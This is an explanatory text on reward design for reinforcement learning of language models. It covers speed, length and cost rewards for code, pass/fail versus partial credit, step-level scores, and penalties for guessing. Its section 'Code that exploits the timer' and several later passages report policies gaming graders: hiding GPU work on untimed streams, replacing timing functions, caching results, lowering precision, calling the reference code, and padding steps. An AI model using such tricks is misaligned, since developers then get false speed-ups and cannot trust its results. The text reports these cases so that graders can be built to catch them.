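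They therefore rebuilt the data, starting from 12,275 problems. They had a language model write programs that generate test inputs and kept only the inputs on which human solutions agreed. This added 430,215 tests of correctness and 352,740 larger "optimization tests" meant to run for longer. After cleaning, 2,723 problems remained. On 1,302 of those, the running times of correct human solutions varied enough to rank programs by speed. With the original tests, at most 3.8% of problems would have met that requirement. They used 1,000 of the 1,302 problems for training and the other 302 for evaluation.

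Where the programs ran mattered as much as the inputs. When the team timed programs on the machines that were also training the model, rerunning unchanged code moved its average rank among human solutions by 41.2 percentage points. Timings were far steadier on a separate service with reserved processor cores, but the service's overall speed drifted. Correcting for the drift raised the rank correlation between new and stored timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

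The service also occasionally failed to run a test, so the reward had to handle missing results. If one test in a thousand fails to run and a program faces 150 tests, 13.9% of correct programs will have at least one missing result. Counting a missing result as a wrong answer would punish all of them. The team reran such tests locally to find out whether the answer was right, but never used the local time, which could be shorter than the service's. For optimization tests, they recorded the maximum time of 10 seconds instead.

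Each training run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about a day on eight machines with eight graphics processors each, so the team first screened the reward designs offline. They used a simulator that replaced the policy's programs with human-written solutions whose running times were already known. They checked whether better sets of solutions received higher average rewards, and rejected designs under which nearly everything failed, nearly everything passed, or weak and strong solutions scored about the same. In the later training runs, the policy wrote correct programs in the fastest 30% more often when the simulated reward had risen more steadily with solution quality (rank correlation 0.79), but the noise in the simulated curve did not predict how often it did so.

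The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 steps. It gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct, and the percentages that were both correct and fast enough to rank with the fastest 50%, 30% or 10% of human solutions. Ranks in the last seven rows come from comparing the program with human solutions test by test.

| Reward in training | Correct | Fastest 50% | Fastest 30% | Fastest 10% |
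|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Correctness, new tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Running time if correct, original tests | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Running time if correct, new tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Log running time if correct, new tests | 42.5 | 21.2 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| One pass/fail: correct and in the top 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 |
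| Gate on correctness, then pass/fail on rank | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| Gate on correctness, then rank in steps | 47.1 | 27.5 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
| Gate on correctness, then continuous rank | 47.6 | 24.3 | 12.7 | 4.2 |
| Sum of correctness and speed, both pass/fail | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 5.2 |
| Correctness and speed as separate tasks | 30.3 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Speed alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

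Chambon and colleagues estimate that a difference of about 2 points between two single runs is significant in the first two columns. By that standard, rewarding the running time itself produced no significant gain in the "fastest 50%" column over rewarding correctness on the same new tests, and it lowered correctness by 3.8 points. Using the logarithm made no real difference. The single pass/fail score gained 10.7 points in the "fastest 50%" column and left correctness about the same.

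Because the sum rewards fast programs even when they are wrong, it gained some speed but lost about 11 points of correctness compared with rewarding correctness on the new tests. Training on speed alone destroyed the policy's ability to write correct programs. An earlier system, Afterburner, also added a score for efficiency to one for correctness. According to Chambon and colleagues, it made programs more efficient overall but raised the share of programs slower than every human solution from 0.33% to 7.33%.

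The continuous rank contains more information than the pass/fail score, yet it did worse. Chambon and colleagues believe this is because a threshold filters out timing noise. The noise gives two programs of nearly equal speed different continuous ranks, and training acts on the difference. With a threshold, both usually get the same reward. The gated results fit this explanation, since ranks in steps did better than the continuous rank but worse than pass/fail.

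But the team ran no experiment that changed only the noise, and some of their figures suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. Repeated measurements moved a program's average rank by only about 3 percentage points, while strong and weak programs were 47 points apart. How much of the reward depends on speed also seems to matter. In the continuous version in the table, correct programs earned between 0 and 1 and incorrect ones −1. When the team narrowed the range for correct programs to between 0.5 and 1, the result in the "fastest 50%" column fell from 24.3% to 21.4%. Narrowing the range shrinks the speed score and its noise in the same proportion, so noise cannot account for that drop. The single pass/fail score depends most on speed, since a slow correct program earns no more than a wrong one.

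A threshold reduces the training signal. When the policy was trained only for correctness on the original tests, 25% of its batches contained no differences in reward, and the top-30% requirement raised this share by about 7 percentage points. Chambon and colleagues compensated with more responses per prompt and larger batches. They also left out the division by the standard deviation, which can magnify a single timing fluctuation.

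Ranking against human solutions was not essential. A fixed limit of 0.5 seconds per test gave 47.3% correct and 29.4% in the fastest half, close to the best result, without any reference times in the reward. Speed depended heavily on the limit, and a limit of 2 seconds gave only 22.1% in the fastest half. Limits set separately for each test from human running times were too strict. They left too many groups without a single success, and correctness after 5,000 steps was 31.0% to 35.5%, compared with about 41% to 43% for similar runs with other designs.

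The results on larger models are less one-sided. For CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta that was already correct about 70% of the time, the sum of correctness and speed did almost as well as the single pass/fail score, with 68.3% correct and 49.9% in the fastest half against 70.2% and 50.4%. A policy that usually solves the problem has less to gain from fast wrong answers. For Qwen 2.5 32B, compared with rewarding correctness on the same tests, the pass/fail score raised the share in the fastest half from 28.7% to 39.6% but lowered correctness from 60.0% to 55.7%. Many developers would prefer the result of a gate followed by ranks in steps, which was 59.6% correct and 36.3% in the fastest half.

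The speed gains carried over to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, but correctness fell somewhat. The version of CWM trained for speed had the faster typical correct program on 82.9% of the problems where it differed from the version trained on correctness alone. It solved 53.9% of all problems in one attempt, against 56.4% for the other version, and the loss was mainly on hard problems.

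Much of the speed came from modest changes. The team had another model classify why the faster program won in 174 comparisons between these two versions. In 47% of them, the version trained for speed won by handling input and output more efficiently, and in another 34% it won through small savings such as tighter loops. It won by changing the algorithm completely in 1%. A reward for speed also encourages models to remove anything that takes time and that no test requires. The trained models tended to drop class wrappers and other structure that the evaluation software needed, because the training tests accepted programs without it.

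### Length and money

Length is a cost too, since every token takes computing time, and most training runs already limit it with a hard cap. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming with a cap of 90,000 tokens. A correct response of 89,000 tokens earned 1 and one of 91,000 earned 0, while nothing distinguished 89,000 tokens from 20,000. Their alternative draws the cap $L$ at random, evenly between 60,000 and 90,000. If $s$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, a response of $|y|$ tokens then earns on average

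$$s \cdot P(L \ge |y|) = s \cdot \frac{90{,}000 - |y|}{30{,}000}$$

for lengths between the two limits. A correct response of 75,000 tokens earns 0.5, and up to 60,000 tokens there is no penalty. The cliff has become a ramp. Other distributions give other shapes, and a bell curve, for example, gives a smooth S-shaped decline.

The penalty multiplies the score for correctness, so a wrong answer earns 0 at any length and the policy gains nothing by giving up early on a hard problem. In the experiment, accuracy rose more steeply with the logarithm of the number of tokens than it did under the fixed cap, so the model was more accurate for the same average length. The comparison covers one model and one kind of task, and the reward with the fixed cap also gave wrong answers 0. It therefore supports the ramp over the fixed cap, but doesn't show how the ramp compares with other length penalties.

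Costs in money need more processing, because prices vary widely. *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions, with the option of paying larger models for help. The raw cost of a call was the larger model's price per token times the number of tokens it wrote. The grader took the square root of this cost and rescaled it so that, among the square roots of the last 1,000 costs, the 5th percentile became 0 and the 95th became 1. It clipped anything outside that range, then subtracted the result from 1 so that cheap calls scored high. If the 5th and 95th percentiles of the square roots were 2 and 12, a raw cost of 4 would score 1, a cost of 49 would score 0.5 and a cost of 144 would score 0. Taking the square root keeps the most expensive calls from compressing the scores of all the others into a narrow range.

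Scoring a call by the percentile of its cost among recent costs keeps the score in a fixed range without requiring prices to be known in advance. But as the policy learns to spend less, the same call becomes expensive by comparison and its score falls, so the weight on cost does not correspond to a fixed price per correct answer.

The total reward was $(1-\alpha)$ times a correctness score, which was 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus $\alpha$ times the cost score. A badly formatted response got only −1, but a well-formatted wrong answer still received its cost score. A wrong answer therefore gets a higher reward than a correct one if its cost score is higher by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. This can't happen when $\alpha$ is 0.5 or less, but the difference needed is only about 0.43 at $\alpha = 0.7$ and about 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.9$.

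| Weight on cost, $\alpha$ | Natural Questions: correct | Cost | 2WikiMultiHopQA: correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8% | 150.6 | 43.4% | 150.8 |
| 0.6 | 38.8% | 150.0 | 42.2% | 113.8 |
| 0.7 | 31.8% | 32.3 | 23.6% | 31.4 |
| 0.8 | 32.0% | 28.9 | 20.2% | 31.4 |
| 0.9 | 24.4% | 5.5 | 25.2% | 6.5 |

Zhang, Feng and You describe the result as a controllable trade-off between accuracy and cost, but on two of the question sets they tested, the results seem to change abruptly as the weight rises. On Natural Questions, a weight of 0.6 changed almost nothing, while a weight of 0.7 cut the cost by nearly four fifths. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.7 removed almost half of the correct answers. A developer who wanted a cost of about 80 could not get it with any of these weights. Setting a limit on cost and adjusting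 the multiplier to meet it targets a chosen cost directly, though this method would also need a gate to keep low-cost wrong answers from scoring best.

### Code that exploits the timer

All of these functions depend on the grader measuring the real cost. In *CUDA-L1*, it did not at first. The grader came from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which a model has to write a faster version of a given GPU program. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and the grader timed only the main stream. The policy learned to write code that opened extra streams and did the work there, so the clock stopped while the computation was still running. Of the 250 programs, 82 used this trick, and the reported overall speed-up of 18 times was false.

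Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent such tricks, so they changed the measurement. The corrected grader waits for every stream to finish before it stops the clock. Some programs returned an object that postponed the calculation until something read it, so the work took place during the check for correctness, after the clock had stopped. The grader now checks that the output is an ordinary block of numbers in memory before it stops the clock. Other programs reduced the size of the task, or stored earlier results and returned them when a new input had the same memory address.

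The team also reduced random error in the timings. Each candidate gets a graphics processor to itself and runs alternately with the reference, in random order, for 30 minutes. The grader divides the measurements into seven groups, discards the evaluation if the groups differ too much, and otherwise takes the median of their averages. A speed-up above 3, or more than twice the previous record, must be reproduced to within 10% on a second processor. This second run catches random errors but would not have caught the trick with the streams, which works on any processor. To catch deliberate exploits, a second model examines the code after any sudden rise in reward, with the three most similar known exploits as examples.

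Weak policies can be especially prone to such behaviour. *Kevin* (2025), another project on GPU kernels, first used a model with 7 billion parameters, which often just called the reference program. If every real attempt in a group fails, a copied solution is the only one with a positive reward, and normalization gives it a large advantage. A stronger starting model helped, but it still rewrote only the trivial operations and left the computationally heavy ones to the original library. The developers then gave zero reward to any response that used that library's operations. Such a rule encourages decoys, and *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists several from its own training runs, including new kernels that the program never calls and kernels whose output it doesn't use.

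Repairing one timer has not ended the problem. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for GPU code, checks submissions as they run and also uses a language model to read the code. It rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5%. Of these, 100 used extra streams, and 134 replaced the timing functions so that they reported shorter times. The largest group, 259 submissions, calculated with less precise numbers than the task required, then converted the result back. Those programs really were faster, and their errors were small enough to pass the check on the output. A timer cannot detect the lower precision, so the grader has to enforce the required precision separately.

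## Should a grader give pass/fail or partial credit?

A *binary score* has two values, pass and fail, while a *graded score* has many, so a response can earn partial credit. In the running-time experiment, Chambon and colleagues got faster programs from a single binary score than from a continuous one, partly, they believe, because the timings were noisy. On many other tasks, however, a binary score gives the policy almost nothing to learn from.

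### How often a binary score gives a signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all pass or all fail, although such a *zero-variance group* costs as much computing time as any other. If each of $G$ responses passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
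|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100% |

At a pass rate of 1%, only about one in thirteen groups of eight responses is informative, so the policy gets the least training signal on the prompts where it most needs to improve. Researchers call a reward sparse if it rarely rises above its lowest value.

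The formula is symmetrical, so a pass rate of 99% wastes as many groups as a pass rate of 1%. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite questions as search queries. With a binary score and groups of eight responses, only 6.5% of groups contained any difference in reward. All eight responses failed in 18.3% of groups, so if the two figures describe similar groups, all eight passed in about three quarters of them. The score had stopped distinguishing good queries from adequate ones, which is a different problem from prompts that are too hard.

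### Remedies that keep the binary score

One remedy is to sample more responses per prompt. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 64 responses is informative 47% of the time. Sampling eight responses to each of eight prompts instead would produce 0.62 informative groups on average, compared with 0.47 for the single large group. The policy produces 0.64 passes on average either way. Larger groups make a particular hard prompt more likely to contribute to an update, but they don't reduce the average number of responses needed to find a pass.

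A second remedy is to discard zero-variance groups and sample new ones until the batch is full, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. Zero-variance groups add nothing to the direction of the update, but keeping them in the average shrinks the step. At a pass rate of 1%, it takes about 104 responses on average to find one group of eight that contains both a pass and a failure.

Filtering questions before training takes less compute. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by writing database queries in SQL. They started with 5,637 hard questions, had the model write 16 queries for each, and kept the 2,913 for which between 2 and 14 were correct. A question at the lower limit has an estimated pass rate of 12.5%, so about 66% of groups of eight would be informative. But such a list goes out of date as the policy improves, and it leaves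 out questions the policy can't answer at all yet.

Developers can also put easier prompts first, so that the policy already has some skill when it reaches the hard ones. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed two to eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in the right places. A random order is correct half the time with two paragraphs and once in 40,320 times with eight. When the number of missing paragraphs rose from two to eight during training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.2 on RULER, a benchmark for work with long texts, and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 67.1. With the same prompts in random order, they scored 69.8 and 65.0. These runs gave partial credit, however, so the benefit of starting with easier prompts may not come from having fewer zero-variance groups.

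Supervised training on correct answers before reinforcement learning raises the pass rate. In Chen and colleagues' project, it increased the share of correct answers on 1,534 test questions from 54.2% to 63.6%. The reinforcement learning that followed added another 1.7 percentage points.

### Where partial credit supplied a signal

None of these remedies helps much if the pass rate is practically zero. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about a user's earlier conversations. The single graphics processor had room for groups of only four. The grader first gave credit for an exact match with the reference answer, and in several hundred steps the policy earned only a small bonus for correct formatting.

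They then switched to token F1, which measures the overlap of words. If $P$ is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

By the fifth step, the average score was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.03. One question asked which music service the user had been using. A trained model answered with a 14-word sentence that included the reference answer, Spotify. A separate judge gave this response 5 out of 5, while an exact match would give it 0 and the F1 formula gives it 0.13. Many of the responses that exact match scored as failures may therefore have differed from the reference answers only in wording.

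The best average F1 rose only slightly, from 0.119 to 0.131 on one set of questions and from 0.141 to 0.155 on another. The judge rated the model with the highest average F1 slightly below the untrained model, at 3.22 versus 3.27 out of 5 on the first set and 3.36 versus 3.39 on the second. Token F1 restored the signal, but a policy can also raise its F1 by leaving out words that aren't in the reference, and a reader may not find the shorter answer any better.

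Partial credit is especially useful when a response has to meet many requirements at once. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about the heart. A judge checked each response against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for that prompt, such as advising someone with chest pain to call emergency services. The team calculated that only 21 of 6,000 responses from training would have passed under an all-or-nothing rule. A response with a rubric score of 0.92 would have earned the same 0 as a useless one. Since the responses came in 1,000 groups of six, at most 21 groups could have given the policy any signal. With partial credit, 62% of the responses earned some credit.

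That comparison only rescores existing responses, because the team did not train a model with the all-or-nothing rule. They did train with four kinds of partial credit, and the results differed widely:

| Reward in training | Correct on test questions |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.2% |
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | 39.6% |
| One overall rating from the judge | 41.2% |
| Rubric score plus a bonus for a perfect response | 49.8% |
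| Rubric score, curved upwards, times a factor for long rubrics | 50.2% |

Training on the weighted sum with fixed weights did not significantly improve the model, so partial credit was not enough by itself. The version of GRPO that Ahmadi and colleagues used divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any factor that all the responses to a prompt share. The factor for long rubrics therefore can't give harder prompts larger updates, although they argue that it does. The other successful reward had no such factor and did just as well.

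The cause of the difference is unclear. The two best models took about 60% longer to respond than the other two trained models, which suggests that they wrote longer answers, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The same judge model scored answers in training and testing, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain would remain under a different grader. A clinician found 34 of 56 responses from the best model acceptable, but did not rate the starting model for comparison.

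Xiao and colleagues trained with both kinds of score. Their graded score was the share of missing paragraphs that the policy put in the right place, provided it used each one exactly once. Their binary score was 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 otherwise. The two worked about equally well on the LLaMA model, but the binary score did much worse on the Qwen model. They suspect that training became unstable because positive rewards were scarce. Why this happened only with Qwen isn't obvious, since LLaMA had the lower RULER score before training (58.8 against 68.9). A developer therefore can't assume that a binary score that worked on one model will work on another.

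The graded score is also a crude measure of progress because it counts only the paragraphs in the right position. If the right order is A, B, C, D, a response of B, C, D, A earns 0, even though it keeps three paragraphs in sequence. A response of A, B, D, C earns 0.5. With eight paragraphs, a random order puts one paragraph in the right position on average, so many of the differences among early responses are due to luck.

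### Where partial credit misled

Chen and colleagues found that partial credit could do harm. Their policy works in two steps. It first chooses the relevant columns of a database, then writes a query with access only to those columns. In the main version, the choice earned credit only if it exactly matched the set of columns that had appeared most often in correct queries for the same question. The alternative gave partial credit:

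$$\max_{S} \frac{|C \cap S|}{|S|} - 0.5\, \frac{|C \setminus U|}{|C|}.$$

Here $C$ is the policy's choice, $S$ ranges over the sets of columns that correct queries have used, and $U$ is the union of those sets. The first term measures how fully the choice covers one of those sets. The second subtracts up to half a point for columns that no correct query has used.

| Reward for the choice of columns | Correct with a fixed query writer | Correct with the full system |
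|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Partial credit | 62.3% | 62.1% |
| Exact match only | 64.2% | 65.3% |

The scores in the middle column measure only the first step, because the chosen columns went to a separate model that did not change during training. Exact matching raised these scores by 2.7 points, while partial credit raised them by 0.8. The full system did worse with partial credit than with no reinforcement learning, by about 23 questions out of 1,534. This result comes from a single model.

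The formula rewards some flawed choices that exact matching would not. Suppose some correct queries have used columns a, b and c, and others a, d and e. Choosing all five earns the full score of 1, the same as choosing only the three that a query needs, because all five have appeared in correct queries. The policy can therefore maximize the score without learning to be selective. Choosing only a and b still earns 0.67, though those two columns may not be enough to write a correct query. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy settled on such incomplete choices.

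They give another explanation, which has less to do with the quality of the score. Choosing columns and writing queries use the same model weights. Partial credit produced a signal for almost every group of column choices, while the score for the queries remained all-or-nothing. For much of training, the updates for choosing columns were about twice as large as those for writing queries. A graded score on one part of a task can therefore outweigh a binary score on another part during training, even if the graded score is accurate.

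In the search project, Bansal and colleagues replaced the binary score with a mixture of two graded scores. The first measured how high the useful documents ranked in the search results, with deductions for badly formed queries and for leaving out important words. The second was a judge's rating on four criteria. The share of informative groups rose from 6.5% to 44%, but retrieval improved by at most 6.7% over training with sparse rewards. Most groups still had no differences in score, perhaps because the policy often wrote the same query several times, and identical queries usually get identical scores.

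Partial credit must therefore produce scores that differ within a group, and the differences must follow progress towards the goal. Exact matching failed the first condition in the project on conversations. The formula for database columns met the first and seems to have failed the second. A developer can check both conditions on responses sampled from the starting policy by counting the groups in which scores differ and comparing the scores with experts' rankings. Bansal and colleagues had experts assess about 100 queries, wrote the judge's criteria from the experts' explanations, and checked that the judge ranked good queries above bad ones before using it in training.

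### Why an accurate grader can teach slowly

The first condition also applies to graded scores that differ only slightly. Without normalization, the gradient for one prompt is the covariance between the reward and the direction that makes each response more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2\right]}.$$

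If the rewards for a policy's responses vary little, the gradient is small, even if the grader ranks every pair of responses correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low variance also keeps the gradient small as training proceeds, so a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward more slowly than a less accurate one whose rewards vary more. Their experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters supported this.

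For example, one reward model might score four responses 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, in the right order. Another might score them 0.1, 0.0, 0.6 and 0.9, swapping the two worst. Without normalization, the second model pushes the policy much harder towards the best response, despite this error. This comparison assumes that both models use the same scale, since multiplying the first model's scores by 30 would raise their variance without adding information.

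The variance of the scores depends on both the grader and the policy. A reward model may clearly separate a weak policy's responses but give almost the same score to everything a stronger policy writes. Testing the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses won't reveal this. Dividing the scores by their group's standard deviation restores the size of the update but also magnifies any noise in them.

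### A graded score as many pass/fail scores

The methods described so far maximize the average reward, which can favour a safe, mediocre response over a rare excellent one. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores but changes how training divides credit among the responses. It extends MaxRL, an earlier method for binary scores, to graded scores.

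Ordinary training with a binary score maximizes the pass rate $p$, while MaxRL maximizes $\log p$. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so a small gain on a prompt with a 1% pass rate counts 100 times as much as in ordinary training. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives a weight of about 10 to prompts with pass rates of either 1% or 99%, whereas MaxRL gives the 99% prompt a weight of only about 1. In practice, MaxRL divides one unit of credit equally among the passing responses in a group, so if four responses pass, each gets a quarter. The model still learns nothing from a group in which no response passes.

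The new method, TailRL, treats a graded score between 0 and 1 as a whole range of pass/fail tests. For each threshold $\tau$, a response passes if its score is higher than $\tau$. If $p(\tau)$ is the chance of passing, then the average reward is the area under the curve of $p(\tau)$. TailRL maximizes the area under its logarithm instead:

$$\int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

High thresholds have low pass rates, so they get more weight.

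In a group of four responses with scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, three responses pass every threshold from 0 to 0.5, so they split the credit for that range equally and each gets 0.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.17. Only the best response passes the thresholds from 0.5 to 1, so it gets another 0.5. The credits are therefore 0, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67, and subtracting their mean of 0.25 gives the advantages.

| Score | Score minus mean | TailRL credit | TailRL advantage |
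|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| 1 | +0.50 | 0.67 | +0.42 |

Plain centring leaves the two middling responses alone, while TailRL makes them slightly less likely. For a group of $N$ responses in ascending order of score, a simple rule gives the credit $\omega$ of each:

$$\omega_{i} = \omega_{i-1} + \frac{r_{i} - r_{i-1}}{N-i+1}, \qquad \omega_0 = r_0 = 0.$$

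The divisor is the number of responses that score at least as high as response $i$. With binary scores, the rule reduces to MaxRL.

The logarithm also connects the method to repeated sampling. For any threshold,

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

and $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all miss it. TailRL therefore improves the expected best score among $k$ attempts for every $k$ at once, with a weight of $1/k$. A group of $N$ responses can't give information about the best of more than $N$, so the sum stops there, or at $N-1$ once training subtracts the group's mean. With groups of eight, a threshold that the policy passes 1% of the time gets a weight of about 6.8, far below the theoretical 100.

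Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had to rewrite correct but slow C++ programs to run faster. An incorrect program scored 0, and a correct one scored its speed-up over the original, so copying the original scored 1. The running times came from a simulator, which removed timing noise. Before training, 74.4% of the responses were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

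The team trained three models with each method. With GRPO, the policy soon learned to copy. More than 98% of its programs were correct, and its average reward settled just below 1. The same happened with RLOO, a similar method whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses in the group. TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92 and was still improving when training ended. On test programs, the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original after TailRL, but no faster after the other two methods.

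For example, suppose a group contains one broken program and three copies, with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1. Plain centring gives each copy an advantage of +0.25. Under TailRL, the three copies share one unit of credit, and each gets only +0.08. As copying becomes more common, TailRL reinforces it less, which leaves more time for a fast program to appear.

Although GRPO and RLOO maximize average reward, TailRL's average was almost three times as high as what they achieved by copying. Their policies stopped producing the rare fast programs before they could learn from them. Giving copies a score of 0, as Chambon and colleagues' single pass/fail score did for slow programs, might also have prevented this, because the policy would have gained nothing by copying. However, TailRL produced more incorrect programs than the other methods, and a developer who runs only one attempt would usually get a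 worse result than the best of 1,024.

TailRL's advantage depends on how rare the best responses are. In another test, the policy had to find a path through a maze described in text. It earned partial credit for ending closer to the exit, and the full reward of 1 only for a shortest path. When the starting policy found a shortest path about 1% of the time, TailRL, GRPO and RLOO performed similarly. When that starting rate was closer to 0.01%, only TailRL learned reliably. GRPO and RLOO could learn from differences in partial credit, but this did not lead them to the shortest path.

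In a third test, models had to click on the right part of a screen. Models trained with TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with one attempt, but those trained with TailRL did much better with several. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed 8 attempts to match what RLOO achieved with 1,024. The advantage is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right attempt from the eight.

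Giving more weight to the highest scores also gives more weight to errors in them. In the group of four above, the best response has half of the total reward but gets two thirds of the credit. If the grader gave it a 1 by mistake, most of the credit goes to an overrated response. All of Ramasubramanian and colleagues' tests used programmatic graders, so they don't show how well the method works with a learned grader that overrates some responses. The spacing of scores still matters. The team proves that giving some thresholds more weight than others is equivalent to transforming the scores first.

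### Scores for individual steps

A grader can also give partial credit by assigning a *step-level score* to each step of a solution or an agent's run, so training can encourage good steps even in a response that fails. The usual grader for this is a process reward model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect steps.

Early results on grading each step of a solution, rather than only the final answer, were mixed. Uesato and colleagues (2022) trained models on school mathematics and found that both kinds of feedback led to about as many correct answers, but models trained with feedback on the final answer alone more often reached those answers through wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions and used them to train a process reward model, which scores each step. It picked a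 correct solution from a large sample for 78.2% of the test problems, against 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers. But they used it only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. DeepSeek (2025) tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 and gave them up, because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and because the team expected the policy to exploit a learned grader.

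Adding up the step scores makes such exploitation easy. If a process reward model gives each plausible step 0.8, a ten-step solution scores 8 and a twenty-step solution scores 16, so the policy can double its reward by splitting steps or restating what it has already shown. If scores are mostly negative, the sum rewards stopping early instead. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that training on sums collapsed almost at once, and they scored a solution by its worst step instead. Padding can't raise this minimum, but a solution with a single safe step may then score higher than a long and mostly sound proof. Potential-based shaping also removes the incentive to pad, because the extra rewards cancel over a finished run.

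A step can also be right without matching the designer's solution. In Chen and colleagues' tests of several models, between 19% and 42% of correct queries used different columns from the reference query. One question was which molecule a certain chemical bond belongs to. The reference query joined two tables to find the answer, but a third table contained it directly. A score that compares the policy's columns with the reference would count using the third table as a mistake.

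They avoided this by taking the target for the first step from the policy's own successes. Whenever a query returned the right result, they added its columns to a record for that question. The most common set in the record became the target, with older entries gradually counting for less. When they used the reference columns as the target instead, the final system was 0.6 points less accurate overall and 4.1 points less accurate on hard questions (53.1% against 57.2%). They also compared each choice of columns only with other choices for the same question, and each query only with other queries, so the policy could not gain by adding steps.

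With separate scores for each step, changes that improved one step often made the other worse. The team therefore removed the conflicting part of each update before combining the updates. Without this fix, the share of correct answers fell to 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% from before reinforcement learning.

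## How should a score treat guessing, abstention and stated confidence?

If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, it rewards guessing over abstaining. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct has a higher expected reward.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to explain why models still hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible falsehoods. In the first stage of training, models learn from large amounts of text, which includes facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the researchers expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of the birthdays. Later training could teach it to abstain instead, but developers choose models and methods by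 their benchmark results, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the team examined use binary scores with no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy can't reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain.

The argument shows which behaviour scores best, but not how strongly training pushes a policy towards it. If eight responses each guess a birthday at random, the chance that any of them is right is about 2%. When none is right, guesses and abstentions all earn 0, so GRPO treats them alike. Most of the pressure to guess must therefore come from prompts where a guess is more likely to be right, and carry over to the rest. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), training with a binary score reduced abstention almost to zero,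 which suggests that the pressure does carry over. Learned graders may add to it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit a preference for confident answers from the people who labelled their training data.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining earns 0. Answering then earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, set $L/(1+L)$ equal to $t$ and solve for $L$:

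$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 for 75%.) A developer can get the same effect by scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention $t$ and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting $t$ from these scores and dividing by $1-t$ turns them into the first set, so GRPO with its usual normalization produces identical advantages.

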